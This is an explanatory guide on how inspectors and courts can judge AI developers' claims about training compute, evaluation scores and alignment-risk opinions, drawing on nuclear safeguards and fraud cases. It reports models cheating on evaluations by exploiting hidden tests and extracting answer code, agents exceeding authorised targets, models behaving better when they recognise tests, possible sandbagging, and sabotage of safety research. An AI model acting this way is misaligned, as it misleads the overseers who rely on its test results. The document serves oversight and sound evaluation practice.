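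The percentage applies to the reported figure, not the true one. A report of 9.6 × 10²⁴ is within the margin if the true total is between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵. For a report of 1.09 × 10²⁵, the range is 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.42 × 10²⁵. Each estimate is inside the other's range, so a company could honestly report either. If the evidence doesn't establish the utilisation, the right answer to "Was this model above 10²⁵?" is "unknown".

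Setting the margin this way allows a report to overstate the true total by up to 43%, but to understate it by only 23%. A company whose true total was 1.3 × 10²⁵ could still report 10²⁵ and stay within the margin.

The margin allows for an inaccurate estimate but doesn't change the threshold. A model that used 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the threshold even if its developer honestly estimated 9.6 × 10²⁴. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Providers whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total during and after training.

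The margin also should not excuse a figure that the company knows is wrong. Suppose its completed logs show 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it reports 9.5 × 10²⁴. A literal reading of the guidelines might allow this, because the true total is only 26% above the reported one. But the Commission introduced the margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete, and a company that knowingly reports less than its logs show is not estimating.

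The head of research's figure of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP raises a similar problem under the state laws. It left out 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, so the true total was 22% higher, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. But the state laws have no such margin, and the error came from omitting a kind of computing that the statute names, not from mismeasurement. If the company had included everything and poor utilisation data had made its estimate too low by the same amount, it could have cited the Commission's margin as evidence that the estimate was reasonable, although no state court would have to accept that.

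### Choosing the lower figure because it is lower

Suppose the company runs both calculations, gets 9.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.09 × 10²⁵, and reports only the lower figure because it is under the threshold. That figure may well be within the margin, and it might be closer to the truth. The company has still done something wrong, because anyone reading "we estimate 9.6 × 10²⁴" will assume this is the company's best estimate. If it had no reason to trust one calculation more than the other, its best estimate was somewhere in between.

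Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both figures and comparing their average with the threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product), while the annex uses the harmonic mean. In this example, both means are about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

A company can have good reasons to prefer the lower figure. Its token count might be exact while the 35% utilisation was a guess, or the chips might have spent some of the 90 days on safety tests, which the guidelines exclude from the total. These reasons are about accuracy, and the company could have given them before it knew which figure would be lower. An inspector can ask when the company chose its method, which method it used for its previous model, and what figure it gave its own finance department.

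A 30% margin offers little protection against this kind of selection. If the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4, the lower figure is only about 15% below their geometric mean. If the true figure were usually near that mean, a company could report the lower figure for every model it trains, and most of its reports would be within the margin.

The Commission may never see a training-compute figure near the EU threshold, because developers have to notify it only if they expect to cross that threshold. It can request documents, and it issued its first formal requests to general-purpose model providers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests concerned safety, security, training data and copyright. If the Commission later requested every compute estimate a company had made, an answer that left out the 1.09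 × 10²⁵ estimate would be incomplete, and the Commission could fine the company without having to show which estimate was right.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission says providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. It then lists what they need not count. The definition that the Illinois General Assembly passed, which follows California's, is much shorter. It covers only the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

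| Kind of computing | EU guidelines (10²⁵) | State definition (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Include | Include |
| Developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Include | Include |
| Generating private synthetic data | Include, even for discarded samples | Silent |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | May omit | Silent |
| Failed or exploratory runs that only teach the researchers something | May omit | Silent |
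| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from | May omit | Silent |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning | May omit | Silent |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | May omit | Silent |
| Modifying another company's model | Modifier generally becomes the provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute | Include material modifications; original run probably counts too |

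A training-compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. Suppose a quarter of the 8 trillion tokens in the example came from another 200-billion-parameter model that the company owns, and that the company discarded nine generated tokens for each one it kept. Generating all 20 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding that to the architecture estimate gives 1.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of 83%, which is far more than the 30% margin and the 13% gap between the methods.

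If the company had published all 20 trillion tokens first, it could have left out that 8 × 10²⁴ and reported 9.6 × 10²⁴ again, even though the trained model would be identical. The Commission makes this exception because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out all reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors would struggle to identify it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. A developer who followed their study instead of the guidelines would therefore give the Commission the wrong total.

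Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about whether a model's attempts at a task count as training compute. The model makes many attempts and then learns from the scores, and the attempts can take much more computing than the learning. For AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹. A developer that counted only the training would report less than 0.2% of the total. The EU's general rule covers the attempts because they contribute to the model's capabilities. The state laws refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning without specifying whether the attempts count, but a reader would normally include them.

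Whether a failed run counts also depends on what the company reuses from it. Under the guidelines, a company may omit an abandoned run if it starts again from scratch and keeps only the lessons its researchers learned. If the final run starts from the abandoned run's parameters, the earlier computing counts. Chip logs cover both cases, so a hardware estimate will be too high unless someone subtracts any excluded computing.

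Suppose a start-up takes another company's open model, which took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it. That adds 22% to the original compute, so under the EU guidelines the start-up would generally not become the provider of the modified model. Under the state definition, the combined total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP may make the start-up a frontier developer, even though it did less than a fifth of the computing. The start-up could argue that the statute covers someone who trains a model "using" that much computing power, and that it used only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

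Legislatures wrote these definitions, so the fair-warning argument from the Wilmington Trust case applies more strongly here than to a company's own framework. A developer that picks a reasonable reading of the state definition should get the benefit of the doubt on whether its figure was false. It can still mislead people if it gives a total without saying what it counted. One more line makes the figure much easier to judge, as in "We used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data."

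### How nuclear inspectors compare quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It has long had to decide, without exact measurements, whether a country has declared a quantity honestly.

A plant's operator measures its material and declares, for example, how much plutonium is in each container. IAEA inspectors pick some containers at random and measure them independently. They compare the difference between the two measurements with a limit based on the known errors of both methods, often three standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of the typical size of the error.)

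Suppose the operator declares 2 kilograms of plutonium in a container, and each side's measurement has a standard deviation of 10 grams. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 14 grams (√(10² + 10²)), so the limit is about 42 grams. A difference of 20 grams is unremarkable, but one of 60 grams needs an explanation. It doesn't prove that anyone has taken plutonium, because the cause might be a faulty instrument or a clerical error.

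Someone could try to beat this test by taking 20 grams from each of 100 containers. Every container would probably pass, but 2 kilograms would be missing. To catch this, inspectors also test the total. Independent random errors partly cancel when added together, so the limit for all 100 containers is only about 420 grams. Errors that affect every measurement, such as a badly calibrated scale, don't cancel, so inspectors have to allow for them separately.

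A compute regulator could use the same test against developers who always choose the method that gives the lower figure. Say a company switches between two methods across ten models and reports the lower figure every time. If its choices had nothing to do with the results, and each method was equally likely to give the lower figure, this would happen about once in a thousand times, so luck is a poor explanation. The company might still have an innocent reason for the pattern, but it should have to state that reason.

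The IAEA's practice of basing the limit on known measurement error is harder to copy. The Commission's 30% is a single figure for every method and every stage of training, and providers judge for themselves whether they meet it. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differ by an implausible amount, such as more than a factor of ten, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. A factor of ten is far too loose near a threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ could supply one accurate estimate and one of 9 × 10²⁴, and the difference would be too small to count as evidence of non-compliance.

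The biggest difference is that an inspector can measure the plutonium again, but would have to repeat a finished training run to measure it, which in the example would occupy 4,000 chips for another 90 days. An inspector with access to the finished model can count its parameters, but has to get the number of tokens and the chip-hours from the company's records. If the company has falsified those records consistently, both methods will give the same wrong answer.

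Cloud providers keep billing and usage data that could serve as independent evidence, and electricity records would give a rough check on the chip-hours. But Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could split its work among several cloud providers, or use one that is part of the same company. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need other governments' help to compel disclosure.

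A regulator could still get closer to the IAEA's system by deciding what counts as training compute before training begins, then requiring both estimates, their inputs and a sample of the original logs for every large model. After a few dozen models, it would know how much honest estimates usually differ and could replace the 30% with a limit based on that evidence.

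## Judging a reported evaluation result

Repeating a finished training run is expensive, but an inspector can usually repeat a test. If she reruns the head of research's virology test and gets a result close to 31%, the claim seems to be true.

But she has confirmed only that one version of the model scored about 31% using particular software, a set number of tries, and one method of marking the answers. A reported score is true or false only for specific conditions like these, and two results from 2026 show how much they can matter.

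### Three time horizons for one model

The research nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and published its evaluation on 26 June. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep running.

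The model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness (the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions). The estimate then depended on how to mark those attempts:

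| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

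How to count a cheated task depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count it as a failure. Someone worried about hacking might not, because breaking into a test environment is a relevant skill. The model might also have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A regulator who saw only "11.3 hours" might conclude that the model needed no special attention.

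### Two harnesses for one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, which operates the benchmark, tested the model on two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

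Those two scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 45 percentage points when both harnesses run at high effort, rather than the 37 points between the headline scores. OpenAI already knew that retained reasoning and condensed conversations mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes their effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

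ARC Prize publishes the Standard harness score to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

Many readers saw a comparison that mixed results from two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it put Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison without that caveat. Astra's 62.7% is the fairer comparison with Sol's 7.8%, and it is still eight times as high.

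### When a single number misleads

A judge can sort statements about these results as follows:

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Testers established that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is over 270 hours." | False | METR called none of its estimates robust |
| "Testers put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours." | Misleading | The figure is real, but the testers doubted it and a different marking rule gives a far higher one |
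| "Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how testers scored cheating. They considered none robust." | Fair | A reader can see what the figures depend on |
| "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the Standard harness." | False | It scored 62.7% |
| "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol." | Misleading | Both scores are real, but they come from different harnesses |
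| "GPT-6 Astra can't score above 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3." | False | It did so on the Provider Adapter |
| "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at max effort and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter at high effort." | Fair | It gives both conditions that differed |

"GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is harder to classify because it is true but can mislead. OpenAI made essentially this claim at launch, in a sentence that did not name the harness. The claim won't mislead someone who wants to know whether Astra can get through the games under any conditions, but it will mislead someone who compares the score with older ones from the Standard harness, unless the harness is named where that person will notice it.

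A low score can mislead too. A company looking for customers has a reason to quote the score from the harness that gives 99.9%. If it were reporting a virology score to a safety authority, it would have a reason to quote the lower result from a different harness. The inspector should therefore ask what the speaker gains from the number before deciding which missing conditions to worry about.

A fair report can still be short. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Because the range is included, readers are unlikely to mistake the estimate for an exact measurement.

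### Seven checks

An inspector with a reported score should ask these questions in order:

1. Which version of the model took the test, and is it the version the statement is about?
2. What harness did the testers use?
3. How much elicitation did they do? Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training.
4. How many attempts did the model get, and did one success count as a pass?
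5. Which results did the testers exclude, and why?
6. How wide are the error bars?
7. Did anyone choose the analysis after seeing the data?

Version comes first because the other answers are of little use if the company tested the wrong model.

### Which model did Google test?

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published any.

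Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that the company had run further safety evaluations, and that these had confirmed it could safely release the model. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card (a document describing a model and its tests). Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

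If she is right, the first reply was false. The timing is suggestive, but Google could have released two different models a week apart, and this account of its replies comes from the group that accused it. On this evidence the right entry is "unknown". Google's records would settle the matter quickly. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, would show whether the model Google tested was identical to the one it served to users.

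Even if Google's first reply was accurate, the old evaluations may not have been good enough. The same underlying model can do much more when it has longer to reason, and a virology or hacking test run at ordinary settings might not reveal those extra capabilities. But the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% doesn't show how much the February update added, because the lower score belonged to Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think.

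The Midas Project asked what Google had published, but Google's second reply was about what it had conducted. Like Bronston's answer about his company's bank account, this reply could be true without answering the question. An inspector should ask for the additional evaluations themselves, with their dates and the exact model version.

A developer may also give testers several versions on purpose. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, apparently with some safeguards removed. The railfree version is better for finding out what the model can do, and the final version is better for finding out what an ordinary user could get from it.

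### Effort and repeated attempts

Elicitation has no natural maximum, because testers can always try another prompt. More reasoning effort usually helps, but on the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. So if a company says it tested a model "at full effort", the inspector should ask which settings it tried and what the model scored on each.

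The effect of extra attempts is easier to calculate. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. "It succeeds 10% of the time" and "It succeeds 65% of the time" could therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same model. GPT-5.3-Codex had 16 tries at each of OpenAI's network scenarios, and one success was enough to count as completing the scenario. Under that rule, a model with only a 5% chance per try would complete a given scenario 56% of the time.

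Estimates of how much extra attempts help can be too high if they are based only on a model's average score. A model that scores 10% on a benchmark might have a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case ten attempts would raise its score to about 65%. Or it might always answer a tenth of the questions correctly and never answer the rest correctly, in which case ten attempts would leave its score at 10%. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each question, because the average score is the same in both.

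Whether one success in ten attempts should count as a success depends on the danger being evaluated. An attacker can run ten pieces of malicious code and see which one works. A novice with ten sets of instructions for making a pathogen, only one of them correct, may have no way to tell which it is. An authority should therefore usually ask for the chance of at least one success when the danger is hacking, but for biological weapons it also needs to know whether the user could recognise that success.

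### Exclusions and error bars

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tests honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. Without making an arithmetic error, the testers could report a score of 40% if they count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, or 57% if they discard those attempts and divide 40 by 70.

Discarding the attempts can bias the result, because it removes tests that are probably unlike the rest. When METR discarded them for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work for a person.

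ARC Prize also reported that the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times faster than the Standard harness and used 49% fewer tokens. It calculated those figures from the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that both harnesses solved. Excluding the rest was sensible, and ARC Prize disclosed it, but the figures don't cover the combinations that only one harness solved.

A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. If the virology test had 100 questions drawn at random from a larger pool, a score of 31% would have a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%. That score would not support a company's claim that the model was "safely below 35%".

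An interval covers only the uncertainty included in its calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval was 5 to 40 hours when cheating counted as failure, but the estimate was over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. The choice of scoring rule therefore mattered more than the sampling error the interval measured. An interval also doesn't account for a weak harness or unnoticed faulty questions.

### What zero successes can show

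"It cannot walk a novice through making a pathogen" might rest on a trial in which 20 novices tried with the model's help and all of them failed. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, look for the largest rate p at which 20 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If all 20 independent attempts fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 14%. This means that 20 failures are too few to exclude a rate of 14%, not that the rate is likely to be 14%. If it were that high, the chance of at least one success in ten more independent attempts would be 78%.

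| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, even a 1% success rate may be far too high, and no company is likely to run 299 trials with human novices.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer reports that a model never misbehaved. Drawing on the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That difference is large for almost any number of trials, but to judge how reliable Astra is, an inspector needs to know how many trials there were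 and whether Astra also ran without production safeguards.

"We found no evidence that the model can do this" and "The model can't do this" are therefore different claims, as were "did not demonstrate" and "does not have" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A judge shouldn't hold a company to the second claim if it made only the first, though the first is misleading if the company barely looked and its audience assumed a serious effort. A company that made the second claim based on only 20 failures claimed more than it knew, even if the claim turns out to be true.

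The head of research could have said, "Twenty novices tried with the model's help, using our standard prompts, and none succeeded. We didn't try further training." The inspector could then work out the 14% herself and decide whether to ask for more tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Running more trials helps only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. In 2025, researchers found that advanced models sometimes noted in their written reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, and that some behaved better when they thought so. In 2026, METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

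Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will break its instructions in only 1% of all tests (20% × 5%). The developer can honestly report that test result, with narrow error bars from thousands of runs. But it would be false to claim that the model breaks its instructions 1% of the time in general, because the rate among customers will still be 5%.

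A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make a low capability score just as unreliable. In either case, the company may not know that its score is misleading.

This makes improvement hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Astra's 0% could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem, that Astra recognised the test, or some of each.

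An inspector can ask whether the testers searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, and whether the model behaved differently when it made them. She can also ask how often the model misbehaves in monitored everyday use. If a company knows that its model often recognises tests but leaves this out of its report, the reported score is misleading even if it is accurate.

### The drug trial in *United States v. Harkonen*

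An instructive case about choosing an analysis after seeing the data comes from medicine. Scott Harkonen ran InterMune, a drug company whose main product, Actimmune, was approved for two rare childhood diseases. He hoped to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, at about $50,000 per patient per year. An Austrian study of 18 people had suggested that it might help. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed, though from the prosecution's side.

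InterMune launched a trial in 2000 in which neither patients nor researchers knew who was getting the drug and who was getting a placebo. The company set its goals in advance. The primary goal was for patients to live longer without their lungs getting worse. Survival was seventh of ten secondary goals, partly because the company expected too few deaths for a reliable analysis.

The trial missed all eleven of its goals. Researchers usually express such results as a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the drug did nothing, and InterMune had set 0.05 as its cut-off. The p-value for the primary goal was 0.52. Deaths were 40% lower among patients on the drug, but the p-value was 0.084, so the difference could too easily have been due to chance.

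InterMune's chief biostatistician, Michael Crager, then looked at patients whose lungs were in better condition, and got a p-value of 0.024. Harkonen told him to split the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, and then combine the mild and moderate ones. In that combined group, 6 of 126 patients on the drug had died (4.8%), compared with 21 of 128 on the placebo (16.4%). The p-value was 0.004. Among the severe cases, patients on the drug died at a higher rate than those on the placebo.

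A p-value of 0.004 would have been impressive if the company had chosen that group beforehand. But if a company makes 20 independent comparisons of a drug that does nothing, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Thomas Fleming, who chaired the trial's outside monitoring committee, compared judging such a result to judging a marksman by a hit when you don't know how many shots he took. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which American judges use, includes the question "How Many Tests Have Been Done?"

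On 28 August 2002 InterMune issued a press release headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". In a second line, the company claimed a 70% reduction in deaths among mild and moderate cases. It admitted in the release that the trial had missed its primary goal. It did not mention that the trial had also missed ten secondary goals, or that the company had picked the mild and moderate group after seeing who died.

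### The conviction and what followed

A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud in 2009 and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. He got three years' probation, including six months' home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. *First Amendment Argument Fails in Appeal of Wire Fraud Conviction* (Walsh, 2013) also lists community service. He was barred from federal health care programmes for five years, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013).

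The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013). Fraud covers misleading statements as well as literally false ones, so accurate figures were no defence. The court also found enough evidence of intent. Harkonen had said he would "cut that data and slice it" until he got the results he wanted, and he had kept the company's clinical staff from seeing the release. The court stressed that his scientific methods were not on trial. A former InterMune statistician had testified that analyses of this kind are "good science" when they suggest ideas for later studies, but that he "winced" at how conclusive the release made this one sound.

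InterMune later ran a study designed specifically for mild and moderate cases, and it found no benefit, according to Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013). The press release would have misled people about the strength of the evidence even if that study had succeeded.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Harkonen's appeal in December 2013. He then tried to reopen the case with new expert evidence. The Ninth Circuit, in *United States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D* (2017), called this evidence "compelling" but found no manifest injustice. It also rejected his complaint that his lawyer should have called experts at the trial. The lawyer had consulted several but decided against calling them because he thought his cross-examination of the government's witnesses had gone well enough and some of the planned testimony might backfire. Lexis Legal News' *Drug Company Founder Fails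 In Attempt To Reverse Conviction At High Court* reported that the Supreme Court declined to review that decision too.

### Did the court punish a scientific interpretation?

Several scientists and lawyers thought that Harkonen was tried for an opinion. Error Statistics' *Bad statistics* (2013) quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Steven Goodman, from an article in *Nature*, asking, "How high does probability have to be before you're thrown in jail?" Harkonen had paid Goodman as a consultant, but Goodman's point doesn't depend on that. A cut-off of 0.05 is a convention, and a result that misses it may still be real. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, argues that Harkonen's inference was an opinion, and that an expert's disagreement doesn't make it a falsehood. PhRMA (2013), the drug industry's trade group, told the appeals court that the First Amendment protects "reasonably debatable" interpretations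 of data.

They have a good argument about the word "demonstrating". Experts can disagree about how much evidence it takes to demonstrate something, but the jury never heard that disagreement because the defence called no expert on medicine or statistics. The trial judge also couldn't identify anyone the release had harmed.

But readers would also have taken the release to describe how the company got its result, which was a matter of fact. InterMune had missed every goal it set, tried several groupings, and reported the best one. That matters to a doctor or an investor under any theory of statistics. The Department of Justice pointed out that Harkonen's later experts said only that a survival benefit was a defensible inference from inconclusive data, whereas the release presented it as proven. Harkonen could have safely published the same 70% figure and the same belief in the drug if he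 had added two sentences explaining where the figure came from.

An AI company would usually search for a low score. Suppose its safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model scores 50% or more on the virology test. The company tries five harnesses, gets 58%, 52%, 47%, 55% and 61%, and reports that the model scored 47%. Someone who reads only that number will think the model is below the threshold, although four of the five results were above it. The state AI laws cover misleading statements and, unlike wire fraud law, don't require proof of intent to deceive. An Attorney General would therefore have an easier case than Harkonen's prosecutors did.

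As with compute estimates, the company might have a good reason for its choice, such as the other four harnesses leaking some of the answers. That reason is much more believable if the company chose its harness and marking rules before the first run. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and when that rule gave a doubtful result, it also published the alternatives. An inspector should ask for the dated test plan and the results of every run, including those the company decided not to use.

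## Judging opinions, forecasts and claims about alignment

An inspector has nothing to rerun to check the head of research's last claim, "The model is aligned." The head of research, if pressed to explain it, might say that the risk from misalignment is low. That is an opinion about how likely a bad outcome is, and some developers now publish such opinions with each major model.

### What "very low" means

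In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic wrote that the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" enabled by its models' misaligned actions was "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. It gave no probability or time period with that rating.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Mythos Preview on which the Opus 5 rating builds, describes the danger more clearly. Anthropic was concerned that a model with wide access inside a powerful organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It gave priority to very large increases in risk, such as a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

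The rating is therefore the probability that a model's actions will raise the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an act of sabotage raised the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 3%. Even someone who discovered the sabotage could not observe that increase, so no measurement could show whether a rating of "very low" had been right.

The label "very low" also covers a range of risks, so a risk can rise without its label changing. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) rated the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed that summer as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating, then rated Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

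The summary of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". On 25 June the company corrected the summary to match the section. A proofreader could find the inconsistency by comparing the two passages, but no test of the models would have shown which label was right.

In September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed the rating to "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios had reported the same change in the company's August risk report (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). The rating went up because Anthropic had become less sure of its evidence, so it reflects what the company knows as well as what its models are like, and two honest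 companies with identical models could publish different ratings.

A developer can make an alignment claim easier to check by tying it to a test. Anthropic, for example, called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". An inspector can check whether this is true by comparing the audit scores, even if she doubts that the audit measures alignment well.

### Three ways an opinion can break the rules

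American securities law has dealt with this problem in detail. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which can make a company liable for an untrue or misleading statement in a share offering without proof that it meant to deceive.

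The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. et al. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). An opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains. But the speaker can still be liable in three situations, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb:

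- The speaker did not actually hold the opinion.
- The statement included a supporting fact that was untrue.
- The speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from it.

*Omnicare* doesn't bind a court applying a state AI law. It is still a closer model than most fraud cases, because section 11 resembles the state bans in both respects.

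Suppose the head of research tells the inspector, "We believe the risk from misalignment is low, because we monitor everything the model does inside the company."

If the head of research says they believe the risk of serious sabotage is low, but they don't believe it, the statement is false, and the inspector doesn't have to show that the risk is high. A message they sent to a colleague the same week putting the chance of serious sabotage at 20% would be good evidence that the statement was insincere.

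"We monitor everything" is a claim of fact, and starting the sentence with "we believe" doesn't change that. If the monitoring covers only 80% of the model's internal use, the claim is false, even if the speaker sincerely believes the risk is low and is right about that.

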